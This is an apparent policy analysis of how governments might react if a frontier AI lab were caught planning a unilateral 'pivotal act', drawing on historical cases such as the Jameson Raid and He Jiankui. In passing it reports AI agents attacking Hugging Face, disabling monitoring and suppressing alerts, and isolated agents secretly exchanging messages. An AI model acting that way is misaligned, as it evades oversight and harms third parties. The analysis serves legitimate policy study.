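The Force appears not to have published its main report by early December, but by then it had met lab executives to discuss how to carry out the Accord. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. The White House said the companies wanted the independent oversight committees to meet by 31 January 2027.

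### Why incident reports could miss a plan

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, is designing the Force's incident-reporting system. Whether it would cover a pivotal act depends on how he defines an incident. On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for labs that train and test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies define a control incident as a significant action that agents take without instructions and that breaks the operator's rules or security measures.

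If a lab's leaders told their agents to attack a competitor, the agents would be following instructions, so a reporting law based on this definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but not a deliberate one. The competitor could still report an ordinary cyberattack once it noticed, but by then the government could no longer prevent it.

The government might also reward labs for reporting incidents. By mid-November the Force was urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software vendor, so this claim needs better confirmation. The policy would make sense for accidents, because companies hide less when they aren't punished for reporting. But if someone noticed a lab's preparations for an attack, the lab could claim that its agents had disobeyed and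 report the preparations as an accident.

After the incidents of 2026, many officials would find that story believable. They would have to check it against the agents' instructions and the staff's messages, but the logs might be incomplete. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Would a deliberate plan get a faster response?

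Officials had reasons to respond slowly in 2026 that would not apply if they discovered a lab's plan while they could still prevent the damage. The attack on Hugging Face was over before they heard of it, and OpenAI said it was fixing its safeguards, so they mostly had to work out what had gone wrong. The June directive suggests that officials act faster when the harm has not yet happened. The Commerce Department acted within hours over what people might do with Fable 5, while state officials took almost four months to sue over the actions of OpenAI's agents.

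Some of that difference may be political, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic. Even so, the government would probably respond to either plan within days, because some of the country's most valuable companies would be demanding protection under the domestic-target plan, and the White House would be worrying about retaliation under the foreign-target plan.

Hawley gave OpenAI about three weeks to answer questions about an actual attack. The contingency memo alone would hardly seem more urgent, so it might not prompt authorities to act faster.

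### Prosecutors alongside civil suits

Evidence of intent would bring criminal investigators in early. FBI agents with a warrant could take the lab's servers, whereas Bonta had to argue with OpenAI over redacted messages. A new Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, would also help the investigators. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, and its targets include companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct.

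If the task force asks, federal prosecutors should notify it before opening an AI investigation and again before seeking charges. This could help prosecutors in different cities work together on a case, but it could also help the administration delay a case against a lab whose capabilities it wanted.

The civil suits would continue and would be easier to win. A lab that had promised the public safe development while secretly preparing an attack would be an obvious target for a deception claim. A state could also ask a civil court to stop the preparations, and it would need less proof than in a criminal trial.

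### Many authorities, the same developer

Many authorities would probably still respond separately to a lab's plan. The Justice Department can coordinate federal prosecutors, but it can't direct state officials. Florida and the other Republican-led states acted against OpenAI even though Trump wanted light regulation. The domestic-target plan could have victims in a dozen states, so even more attorneys general might sue. The federal government could more easily handle the foreign-target plan alone, although California could investigate any lab based there.

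Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to investigate what AI companies have been doing for the past two years (*DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). An administration that wanted to take over a lab's plan quietly would have to hide the deal from committees with subpoena power.

The lab's ownership seems least likely to change. By 19 November, less than two months after pausing training, OpenAI had two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter *AI #195*. Florida wanted outside approval for new models, and California wanted safer practices, but neither is known to have asked a court to replace Altman or transfer the company's models to someone else. Doing so would have made little sense after an accident, since a new owner could have had the same trouble with the same agents. A deliberate plan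 would be a good reason to remove the people who approved it, but not necessarily to take the company from its shareholders.

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to private business decisions. If a lab's own leaders turned out to be the threat, officials who agreed would have a strong case for putting government staff inside the company.

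OpenAI probably avoided some pressure by acting before anyone forced it to. It paused training, published reports on the attack and agreed to let in at least some outside evaluators, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. An exposed lab could try something similar by dismissing the people behind the plan and inviting inspectors, but a voluntary pause would reassure few officials if the chief executive had approved the plan.

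## Earlier private actors who planned or took unilateral action

Nobody accused the AI companies in the 2026 disputes of planning unilateral action, so evidence about people who planned it has to come from other fields.

Two of the cases below, the Jameson Raid of 1895–96 and an attempted coup in Equatorial Guinea in 2004, involved force against a foreign government, much like the foreign-target plan. In the other two, a scientist edited the genes of human embryos and a small company released sulphur dioxide to cool the planet. Both claimed to be doing good, as people planning a pivotal act would.

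### The Jameson Raid

The British South Africa Company, a private business, governed what became Rhodesia under a royal charter of 1889 and had its own armed police. Its managing director, Cecil Rhodes, was also prime minister of the Cape Colony. In 1895 he planned to bring down the government of the Transvaal, an independent republic with enormous goldfields. Its rulers, the Boers, descended mainly from Dutch settlers. Tens of thousands of foreigners, many of them British, had moved to Johannesburg, where they paid heavy taxes and mostly could not vote. Rhodes wanted them to revolt, and company police would ride in from the border to help.

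Rhodes later justified this to a journalist in terms that resemble the argument for a pivotal act. He said the foreigners would soon have overthrown the Boers anyway and set up a republic hostile to Britain, which would have drawn in the other colonies, so he had to act first. Henry Labouchere, an MP who sat on the parliamentary inquiry, pointed out in a Commons debate that Rhodes had also admitted to financial motives (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 July 1897 vol 51 cc1093-182*).

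After repeated delays to the revolt, Leander Starr Jameson, the company's administrator, lost patience. On 29 December 1895 he crossed the border with about 500 men, without waiting for Rhodes to approve. His men cut the telegraph wires to Cape Town but missed the line to Pretoria, the Transvaal's capital, so Boer forces tracked them almost from the start. The planned uprising in Johannesburg did not happen. Jameson surrendered on 2 January, after about 20 men had died. The Boers also captured an officer's dispatch box containing telegrams about the plot and the key to their code.

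Joseph Chamberlain, Britain's colonial secretary, disowned the raid while it was still under way and told British subjects not to help. The Boers handed Jameson and his officers to Britain for trial. Krout, an American visitor, writes in *The Jameson Trial* (1899) that when they first appeared in a London court, the public cheered so loudly that the magistrate threatened to clear the room. Krout adds that the lawyers had some trouble working out what the offence was, because no statute had been written with anything on this scale in mind. They settled on the Foreign Enlistment Act of 1870, which banned unlicensed military expeditions against friendly states and carried at most two years in prison.

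The jury convicted Jameson and five officers in July 1896. Jameson got 15 months in prison and his second-in-command got 10, but the authorities released Jameson that December because he was ill. Hansard's *HC Deb 06 May 1898 vol 57 cc538-652* quotes the Lord Chief Justice telling the jury that preparing the expedition with the intention of attacking was an offence even if it never set out. Officials who had discovered the men waiting at the border could therefore have prosecuted them before they attacked.

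### Why Rhodes escaped prosecution

Nobody charged Rhodes, although two parliamentary inquiries blamed him. The Spectator's *25 JULY 1896, Page 3* reports that a committee in the Cape held him responsible, finding that he "directed and controlled the combination" that made the raid possible, though it accepted that he had not ordered Jameson to enter the Transvaal at that moment. According to a speech in Hansard's *HC Deb 04 August 1897 vol 52 cc337-60*, the House of Commons committee found in 1897 that he had deceived Britain's high commissioner in South Africa, hidden the plan from most of his own board and let his subordinates believe that their superiors approved.

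Chamberlain told the Commons that Rhodes had made "one gigantic mistake" but that the government would not prosecute him. He said a trial would be a farce and that Rhodes had already lost his premiership, his post at the company and much of his reputation. He also worried about losing South Africa. The Cape's new prime minister had written to him that most English colonists there strongly supported Rhodes and would resent even his removal from the Privy Council, an honorary body of royal advisers. A motion regretting that the committee had recommended no action against Rhodes lost by 304 votes to 77, according to Hansard.

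By May 1898 the company's shareholders had voted Rhodes back onto the board. The MP John Ellis complained that Rhodes had let his officers go to prison without admitting his own part. Jameson's career also recovered, and he became prime minister of the Cape in 1904 and a baronet in 1911. People who plan to disable Chinese data centres could attract similar sympathy if the public saw them as patriots who had gone too far.

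### How Britain took the company's police

During the raid Chamberlain had warned Rhodes that the company's charter would be in danger if Rhodes was involved. Rhodes was deeply involved, but the company kept its charter. Chamberlain explained in 1897 that the witnesses from South Africa, including some friendly to the Transvaal, opposed direct rule of Rhodesia from London because they expected the Treasury to refuse to pay for its development. The company had raised about £6 million and never paid a dividend, so the government could develop the territory cheaply as long as private investors stayed hopeful.

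Britain did take away the company's ability to start another war. Chamberlain said that "from the moment of the Raid" the government had transferred the whole military force from the company to Imperial officers. An 1898 order, printed in the government's official Gazette, made this permanent by putting the armed police under the "direct control and authority" of the high commissioner. The new arrangements also included a resident commissioner to watch the administration for London and four elected members on the local council. Ellis thought the commissioner's powers were too weak and the elected members would do what the company wanted.

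These changes also had other causes. The raid had left Rhodesia with few police, and in March 1896 the Ndebele rose against the company in a war that lasted into 1897 in parts of the country. Sir Richard Martin, whom Chamberlain had sent to investigate, reported that company officials had used forced labour. Some new supervision would probably have followed without the raid, but the transfer of the police was a direct response to Jameson's use of them in it. The company continued to govern, and its charter ran until 1924, according to Zim Field Guide's *The British South Africa Company*.

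### What the colonial secretary knew

Historians still dispute how much Chamberlain knew beforehand. In late 1895 his department was negotiating to transfer the Bechuanaland Protectorate, which bordered the Transvaal, to the company, and Jameson's men gathered on a strip of land there. Rhodes's agent Rutherfoord Harris said he had hinted to Chamberlain why the men were there. Chamberlain replied that he had refused to hear anything in confidence, and that his officials could easily have missed a "guarded allusion" in hours of talk about land.

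The telegrams that Rhodes's agents had sent from London made the dispute worse. Chamberlain read them in June 1896 and returned them to Rhodes's solicitor, who later refused to give some of them to the Commons committee. The committee finished without the missing telegrams and found that nobody at the Colonial Office had received information that should have made them aware of the plot. In the 1897 debate Chamberlain conceded that a few of the published telegrams implied his department was complicit, and that some of the missing ones no doubt did too, but he argued that they were only one side's reports of conversations. Some MPs remained unsatisfied. Hansard's *HC Deb 20 February 1900 vol 79 cc599-699* (1900) records another demand to investigate the department, made when Britain was already at war with the Transvaal.

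The inquiry looks less reliable now because at least one witness protected his superiors. Sir Graham Bower, the senior official under the high commissioner, refused to incriminate either the high commissioner or Rhodes, and the refusal ruined his career, according to HiPSA's *Sir Graham Bower's Secret History of the Jameson Raid*, a publisher's description of Bower's papers. HiPSA also says Rhodes had told him about the plan in confidence. Bower wrote his own account in 1901 and asked his sons not to publish it until after his death.

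The historian Jean van der Poel made a detailed case that Chamberlain was complicit. She thought Rhodes's associates had threatened to expose Chamberlain, which would explain why he assured the Commons that Rhodes was still a man of honour. A reviewer in The Spectator's *15 FEBRUARY 1952, Page 17* objected that Chamberlain was answering a specific accusation of share-rigging. Chamberlain's biographer J. L. Garvin rejected the whole charge. Papers Past's *JAMESON RAID*, a newspaper notice of Garvin's book, quotes what Chamberlain reportedly said when he heard the news: "If this succeeds, it will ruin me."

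Some historians distinguish what Chamberlain knew about the uprising from what he knew about the raid, and this fits the evidence best. He told the Commons that his department had been thinking about a revolution in Johannesburg for a considerable period, so he expected one and may well have hoped Britain would benefit. It is much less clear whether he knew that Jameson would invade without one.

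This suggests that, besides punishing a plan or co-opting it, officials could listen sympathetically, do nothing to stop it, and condemn it once it failed. The people behind the plan would then have evidence of that sympathy to bargain with. One member of the committee said that Rhodes's side had used the telegrams to intimidate "one public Department after another". If someone in Washington had privately encouraged a lab to prepare an attack on Chinese data centres, the lab's lawyers would keep the messages, and prosecutors might be less willing to bring a case.

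### The 2004 plot against Equatorial Guinea

In 2004 Simon Mann, a former British special-forces officer, planned to overthrow Teodoro Obiang, president of Equatorial Guinea, a small oil-producing state in Central Africa. Prosecutors alleged that the plotters intended to install an exiled politician, Severo Moto, in return for oil rights. On 7 March police in Zimbabwe arrested Mann and nearly 70 other men after their plane landed in Harare to collect weapons. Police in Equatorial Guinea soon arrested an advance party led by Nick du Toit, a South African arms dealer.

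South African intelligence learned of the plot first, through a tip from Nigel Morgan, a security consultant who knew Mann. South Africa then warned the other two countries. The plotters kept going without realising that several governments knew.

The men who travelled got the harshest punishments. A court in Equatorial Guinea sentenced du Toit to 34 years in prison. Mann got seven years in Zimbabwe for weapons offences, later reduced to four, and then 34 years in Equatorial Guinea after Zimbabwe handed him over. Obiang pardoned both men in November 2009. Most of the men on the plane spent about a year in a Zimbabwean prison for immigration offences. Zimbabwe confiscated the plane.

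South Africa could also prosecute people at home, because a 1998 law banned its citizens and residents from giving foreign military assistance without permission. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, was living in Cape Town and had helped pay for a helicopter. In January 2005 he admitted breaking the law through negligence and accepted a fine of three million rand, then about $500,000, and a suspended prison sentence. Several other participants made plea deals, but the case against eight more failed in 2007. Parliament passed a stricter law in 2006, but the government had not brought it into force more than a decade later.

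As with the raid, people asked which governments had known. Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, admitted in November 2004 that his department had received reports in late January of a possible coup, over a month before the arrests. Mann told his trial that Spain and South Africa had approved of the plot, but both denied having done so. He was Obiang's prisoner at the time and had strong reasons to say what his captors wanted, so his claim is weak evidence.

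### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos and had them implanted. The fathers had HIV, and he tried to disable a gene that the virus usually needs to enter cells, so that the children would resist infection. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. Most experts thought the experiment was reckless because doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father from passing on HIV and nobody knew what else the edits might do.

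Journalists found the trial's registration documents and published the story on 25 November 2018, just before a conference in Hong Kong where he was due to speak. He then announced the births. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had tried to talk him out of them, but none had alerted the Chinese authorities. This precedent is a reason to doubt that a lab's outside advisers would report a pivotal act.

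China's health ministry ordered an investigation the day after the story broke, and the government suspended his research within days. Investigators announced in January 2019 that he had forged an ethics approval and deliberately avoided supervision. His university dismissed him the same day. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. One colleague got two years, and another got a suspended sentence.

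Prosecutors had to charge him with the general offence of practising medicine illegally, because China's guidelines banned such experiments but carried no criminal penalty. Since March 2021, the criminal code has made implanting a gene-edited embryo in a person punishable by up to seven years in prison in serious cases. The university stayed open and Chinese scientists continued to edit genes in the laboratory, but the state did not adopt his project. He left prison in 2022 and returned to research.

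### Make Sunsets and the climate

In April 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, released two balloons in Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. High in the atmosphere, this gas can form tiny particles that reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. This happens naturally after volcanic eruptions, and some scientists have proposed doing it on purpose. Iseman did not ask for permission, and he did not fit equipment to check whether the gas reached the stratosphere. He then co-founded a company, Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits" to pay for more releases.

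MIT Technology Review reported the launches in December 2022. About three weeks later, Mexico's environment ministry said it would prohibit such experiments, complaining that the company had not told the government or nearby communities. Make Sunsets stopped launching there and moved to Nevada.

The American authorities were slower. A 1971 federal law requires people who try to modify the weather to report it but not to get permission, so Make Sunsets could file its reports and continue. In April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency gave the company 30 days to explain where it got its gas and what it was releasing. No fine or criminal charge appears to have followed. Florida made geoengineering a crime that year, though conspiracy theories about aircraft trails influenced that decision at least as much as Make Sunsets did.

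A few grams of sulphur dioxide can't measurably change the climate, so governments had little reason to hurry. The case is better evidence of the limits of weak rules than of how governments respond to emergencies. A company can comply with a reporting law and still do something that most governments would want to decide on themselves.

### The cases compared

| | Jameson Raid | Equatorial Guinea plot | He Jiankui | Make Sunsets |
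|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | Support a revolt in the Transvaal with company police | Overthrow the president, allegedly for oil rights | Create children resistant to HIV | Cool the planet with sulphur dioxide |
| **How it came out** | The invasion itself; captured telegrams | Tip-off to South African intelligence | Journalists, then his own announcement | Journalists, with the founder's cooperation |
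| **Punishment** | Prison for Jameson and five officers; none for Rhodes | Up to 34 years abroad, later pardoned; fines and suspended sentences in South Africa | Three years; shorter or suspended sentences for two colleagues | None known |
| **Organisation** | Kept its charter, lost its armed police | Group broken up, plane confiscated | University dismissed him and continued | Left Mexico, continued in the US |
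| **New rules** | Closer British supervision, 1898 | Stricter South African law, long not in force | Criminal ban from 2021 | Mexican ban announced; some US state bans |
| **Control afterwards** | Company governed; Britain commanded the police | Obiang stayed in power | State regulators and ethics committees | Company kept its balloons; states could forbid launches |

None of these governments nationalised the organisation involved. Britain came closest, but it took only the part of the company that it considered dangerous. For a lab, the equivalent would be the government taking custody of an attack model and leaving the rest of the business with its shareholders. Britain stopped there because officials did not want to pay for what private investors were already funding, a concern that would also be familiar in Washington.

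Legislation was slow even when officials moved quickly. Britain took over the company's police almost at once but needed nearly three years to write the new constitution. China suspended He Jiankui within days and changed its criminal code more than two years later. In the meantime, prosecutors used existing laws, which could mean a light sentence for a serious act, as in Jameson's case.

Both plots against foreign governments left suspicions that some officials had known and kept quiet, and in both the backers got off more lightly than the men who carried them out. He Jiankui, by contrast, led his project and received the heaviest sentence. Unlike Rhodes, he had no political following and no territory to run. Chamberlain said openly that opinion in the Cape affected his own options. A lab's chief executive with friends in the White House and a product the army used would be in a position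 closer to Rhodes's than to He's.

The punishments depended more on which government was prosecuting than on how much harm was done. The raid killed about 20 people, but Britain was trying its own popular hero, and he spent only a few months in prison. Obiang was trying people who had come to overthrow him, and du Toit served more than five years even though Mann's men were arrested before they fired a shot. An American lab's leaders would probably be safer in an American court than in a Chinese one, at least if their target was foreign.

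### How much a frontier lab resembles these actors

These cases are famous partly because they failed or caused a scandal. Few people would hear of a plot that a government quietly stopped, and historians might describe one that it quietly adopted as government policy. A government may also respond very differently to a plot that succeeds. In January 1893 a group of mostly American and European businessmen overthrew Hawaii's queen while American sailors and marines stood nearby. President Grover Cleveland condemned the coup and refused to annex the islands, but the United States annexed them in 1898 under his successor, and none of the plotters went to prison. Adding this case to the table would make co-option look much more likely.

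None of the four cases shows how a government would respond to the contingency memo alone, since everyone involved had gone well beyond writing a document. None closely matches the domestic-target plan either. He Jiankui acted in his own country, but he did not attack competitors, and no other company asked the state for protection.

The largest difference between Rhodes's company and a frontier AI lab is their power relative to the government. The company governed a territory larger than Germany is today, but Ellis noted that its last census counted only 5,708 white settlers, and it had lost a battle with Boer farmers in four days. Britain could take over the company's police by changing who gave the orders, because Imperial officers already knew how to command men with rifles. A government that seized an attack model might need the lab's own engineers to understand it, which would give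 them more bargaining power than Jameson's officers had.

The victims were also weak. The Transvaal could defeat 500 invaders but could not threaten London, so Chamberlain had 18 months to hold inquiries and repair relations. After an attack on Chinese data centres, the president might have only hours to calm a nuclear power, which would make quick, public arrests more tempting.

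## Whether safety researchers would lose their place in policy-making

Many AI safety researchers share the fears behind a pivotal act but would never help with one. If a lab were caught planning one, they might still lose advisory posts, government jobs or access to officials because of the plan. This prediction would fail if they had no such positions to lose, or if officials pushed them out for some other reason.

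### How suspicion could spread

Officials would probably look at people's employers first, because checking whether someone worked at the exposed lab is much quicker than finding out what they think about unilateral action. Former employees could therefore suffer even if they had left because they distrusted the lab's leaders. Searching for people's views might not work much better. Andrew Critch argued publicly against pivotal acts, but a hurried aide who searched for the phrase would find his name alongside those of people who support them.

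Officials could quietly exclude researchers by refusing them security clearances, because judges rarely question a refusal. The clearance guideline on allegiance covers association or sympathy with people who commit sabotage against the United States. A researcher who had written papers with one of the planners might struggle to show that the connection was only professional, particularly if the plan had a domestic target. Without a clearance, she could not work on the government's classified tests of AI models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center says in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the administration is presenting model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy. If officials keep more safety work secret for that reason, a refused clearance would shut her out of more of it.

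Some officials would avoid safety researchers, even ones they didn't consider dangerous, because they would be embarrassed if a newspaper printed a photograph of them together. This kind of exclusion is hard to measure because there is no record of meetings that nobody arranged.

Opponents of AI regulation would also use the scandal. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote that "one reaps what one sows", according to Just Security. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington". But he also criticised the government for politicising AI, so critics of the safety movement won't necessarily support punishing the movement.

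David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had already complained of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to win favourable regulation, according to Platformer. He and the other critics were attacking people for issuing warnings. If a lab had acted on its warnings by preparing an attack, they could argue that such fears turn people into saboteurs. Uninvolved researchers would find that argument much harder to answer than the existing complaints.

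### Oppenheimer and his colleagues

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, became the US government's most influential scientific adviser after the war. From 1947 he chaired the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead anyway. Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but stayed on as a consultant with a security clearance.

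In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The government suspended Oppenheimer's clearance the next month. After a hearing in spring 1954, a three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one, on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Its majority cited defects of character and his associations with Communists. Many scientists thought he was really being punished for his advice on the hydrogen bomb.

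Oppenheimer's colleagues kept their posts. Isidor Rabi had gone further than Oppenheimer in 1949, signing a statement with Enrico Fermi that called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Rabi chaired the advisory committee from 1952 to 1956, and kept the post after testifying for Oppenheimer. Hans Bethe, who had also opposed the crash programme, testified for Oppenheimer too. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Eisenhower moved his science advisers into the White House, and both Rabi and Bethe served on the new committee. In 1958 Bethe led a panel that studied a ban on nuclear tests.

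A list of committee members can't show how freely they spoke. Some historians think that later advisers kept more to technical questions because they had seen what happened to Oppenheimer. The government also had little choice but to keep consulting physicists, since few people understood nuclear weapons and many of those who did agreed with him. Oppenheimer had given unwelcome advice and had old Communist ties, but nobody accused him of planning to use a weapon on his own authority. Physicists who shared his views might have fared worse if he had been accused of that.

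### The OpenAI directors and Paul Christiano

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four then left the board: Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Much of the press coverage blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people worried about AI.

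The directors had used a power they legally held, so their action was a much milder case of acting alone than a pivotal act. It did them little lasting harm outside the company. Toner testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, the same month that Sutskever's new AI company raised $1 billion. In August 2026 Toner, by then executive director of her Georgetown centre, discussed escaped AI agents on an expert panel in Washington, according to LawAI (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress, gave the keynote.

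Paul Christiano's case is a better test of the prediction because he had no part in the board's decision. He had helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control. He had also said publicly that he saw a substantial chance of AI causing a catastrophe. In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat reported that the government planned to give him a senior post at the new US AI Safety Institute. Some staff at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), were threatening to resign, reportedly because they feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

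The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed Christiano head of AI safety the following month, and no mass resignation followed. The reports that civil servants objected to him relied on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how much the OpenAI affair contributed to their objections. Still, the reports suggest that civil servants can object to a researcher's intellectual circle as well as his conduct, and that a minister who wants his expertise can overrule them. By September 2026 Christiano was on OpenAI's board, which had lost three members after the failed attempt to remove Altman.

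### The director who lasted a few days

The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, but the center still tested frontier models. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it, but he was gone within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the government removed Burns once the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court.

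Accounts differ on whether he had started the job. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed him out after four days, while Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, says he was still being onboarded when the department picked someone else. The department thanked him and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

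Burns's LinkedIn page said he had worked at Anthropic since December 2024. Presumably, whoever chose him knew this and didn't mind, but someone more senior later objected. His losing the job is the strongest evidence for the prediction, because nobody had accused him of wrongdoing. But if the Post was right, he lost it because of his former employer and not his views, so a university researcher who was just as worried about AI might have kept it. Anthropic had only refused a contract term, so the same officials would probably be at least as harsh towards former employees of a lab that had planned an attack.

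His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and had never worked for a frontier lab. Fall resigned in July after three months. The administration did not explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, so his departure is weak evidence of how it treats safety researchers.

### Who advised the governments in late 2026

Few safety researchers had a senior role in the US government by the end of 2026. The table lists the people named in the Super Intelligence Force's charter, according to Hindustan Times; a member named in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026); and leading figures at three other bodies.

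| Body | People | Main background |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton (chair); Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor (vice chairs); JD Vance, Pete Hegseth and Scott Bessent among the members; David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice as outside participants | Law, finance, business and politics |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Sacks among the members | Sacks: venture capital |
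| US testing institute | Arvind Raman, acting director | Academic engineering |
| British AI Security Institute | Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung among its technical leaders in 2025 | Research at AI labs |

None of the people named on the Force is known for research on AI safety. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the science advisers' report for the Force will cover model control, which is close to what safety researchers study. But one of those advisers, Sacks, had mocked safety researchers. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* lists the groups that the Force plans to consult, which don't explicitly include independent safety researchers.

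Technical expertise of any kind was scarce. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that influence over AI policy was moving to officials such as Treasury Secretary Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's models to him, and one source said companies trusted him as "a sober actor". Meanwhile, a senior adviser to the national cyber director was preparing to leave.

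The testing institute had also lost standing. Raman, who directs NIST, became its acting head in July, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). That month the White House left the institute out of Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. By November it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials will alter the institute's findings to suit the industry, while others hope being closer to the president will bring it more money.

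All this happened without a lab being exposed for planning a pivotal act. In Washington, safety researchers would therefore mostly miss out on posts they had hoped to get from the new Congress or the next president, and it would be hard to prove that the scandal was the cause.

Safety researchers have more to lose in Britain. The AI Security Institute hired many of its technical staff from the labs. Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and also became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025. If OpenAI were the exposed lab and officials applied the test that apparently led to Burns losing his job, they would have to remove both. British ministers would be reluctant, because they would need their own experts to work out what the American lab had built.

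LawAI notes that the institute was among the organisations that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in summer 2026. It survived that embarrassment, and in November its budget was still about eight times the $10 million that its American counterpart receives each year.

### When a scandal makes experts more useful

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let outside safety researchers investigate. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, published reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Christiano's Alignment Research Center had set up METR, so OpenAI was relying on the same circle of researchers whose influence had reportedly alarmed NIST staff two years earlier.

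More work soon followed. In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. California passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Accounting firms might serve as the external auditors due under the White House Accord, but they would probably need to hire people who understand how models misbehave.

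Members of Congress also showed interest in government testing. Republican senator Ted Budd praised the institute's "informed experts" in his June *CAISI Letter* (2026) and asked for more of their research. Representative Jay Obernolte wanted to make the institute permanent in law, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

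Even the Trump administration wanted safety work while it was excluding a safety researcher. Officials objected to Burns, but within weeks of his removal they expanded his former institute's work, giving it the early access that three companies promised the government that spring. Similarly, after a lab was exposed, the government could distrust everyone who had worked there but urgently need somebody to study its model.

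The Associated Press points out that outside evaluators are still in a weak position because labs can limit what they see or stop using them. A government that had discovered a secret plan would have good reason to stop leaving those choices to the labs. But if evaluators had been working inside the exposed lab without reporting the plan, officials might ask whether they were incompetent or had known about it.

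The July attack was also the kind of accident safety researchers had warned about, so it made them look right. After a pivotal act, the same warnings would look like a motive for it. The researchers could reply that most of them reject unilateral action, but newspapers would be printing messages at the same time from colleagues who didn't.

### Which effect would be stronger

The government would probably exclude safety researchers at first, especially from political appointments, because a president can drop a nominee in an afternoon without showing that the nominee did anything wrong. Demand for their technical work would grow over the following months, as officials tried to understand the seized model and check whether other labs had something similar. Scientific advisers gained influence after Sputnik, only three years after Oppenheimer lost his clearance, but a government holding a dangerous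 model would need technical help sooner than that.

Whether safety researchers kept their place would depend a great deal on how the plan came to light. If a safety researcher inside the lab reported it, others could cite her as proof that people in their field report such plans as well as make them. If leaked messages showed that well-known researchers had heard of the plan and kept quiet, like the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's experiment, many more researchers would come under suspicion. Officials could then remove people for concealing the plan, without having to discuss their opinions.

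Safety researchers' place in policy-making would also depend on whether the government could replace them. If the NSA and military contractors had enough people who could test frontier models, officials wouldn't need anyone from the safety community. The agency and its contractors probably don't have enough yet, given how much the government relied on the labs' own engineers in 2026. Congress and the states could also hire or consult people whom the White House had rejected. Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 will want witnesses who disagree with the administration, although they might hesitate to invite anyone with ties to a lab that had planned to attack American companies.

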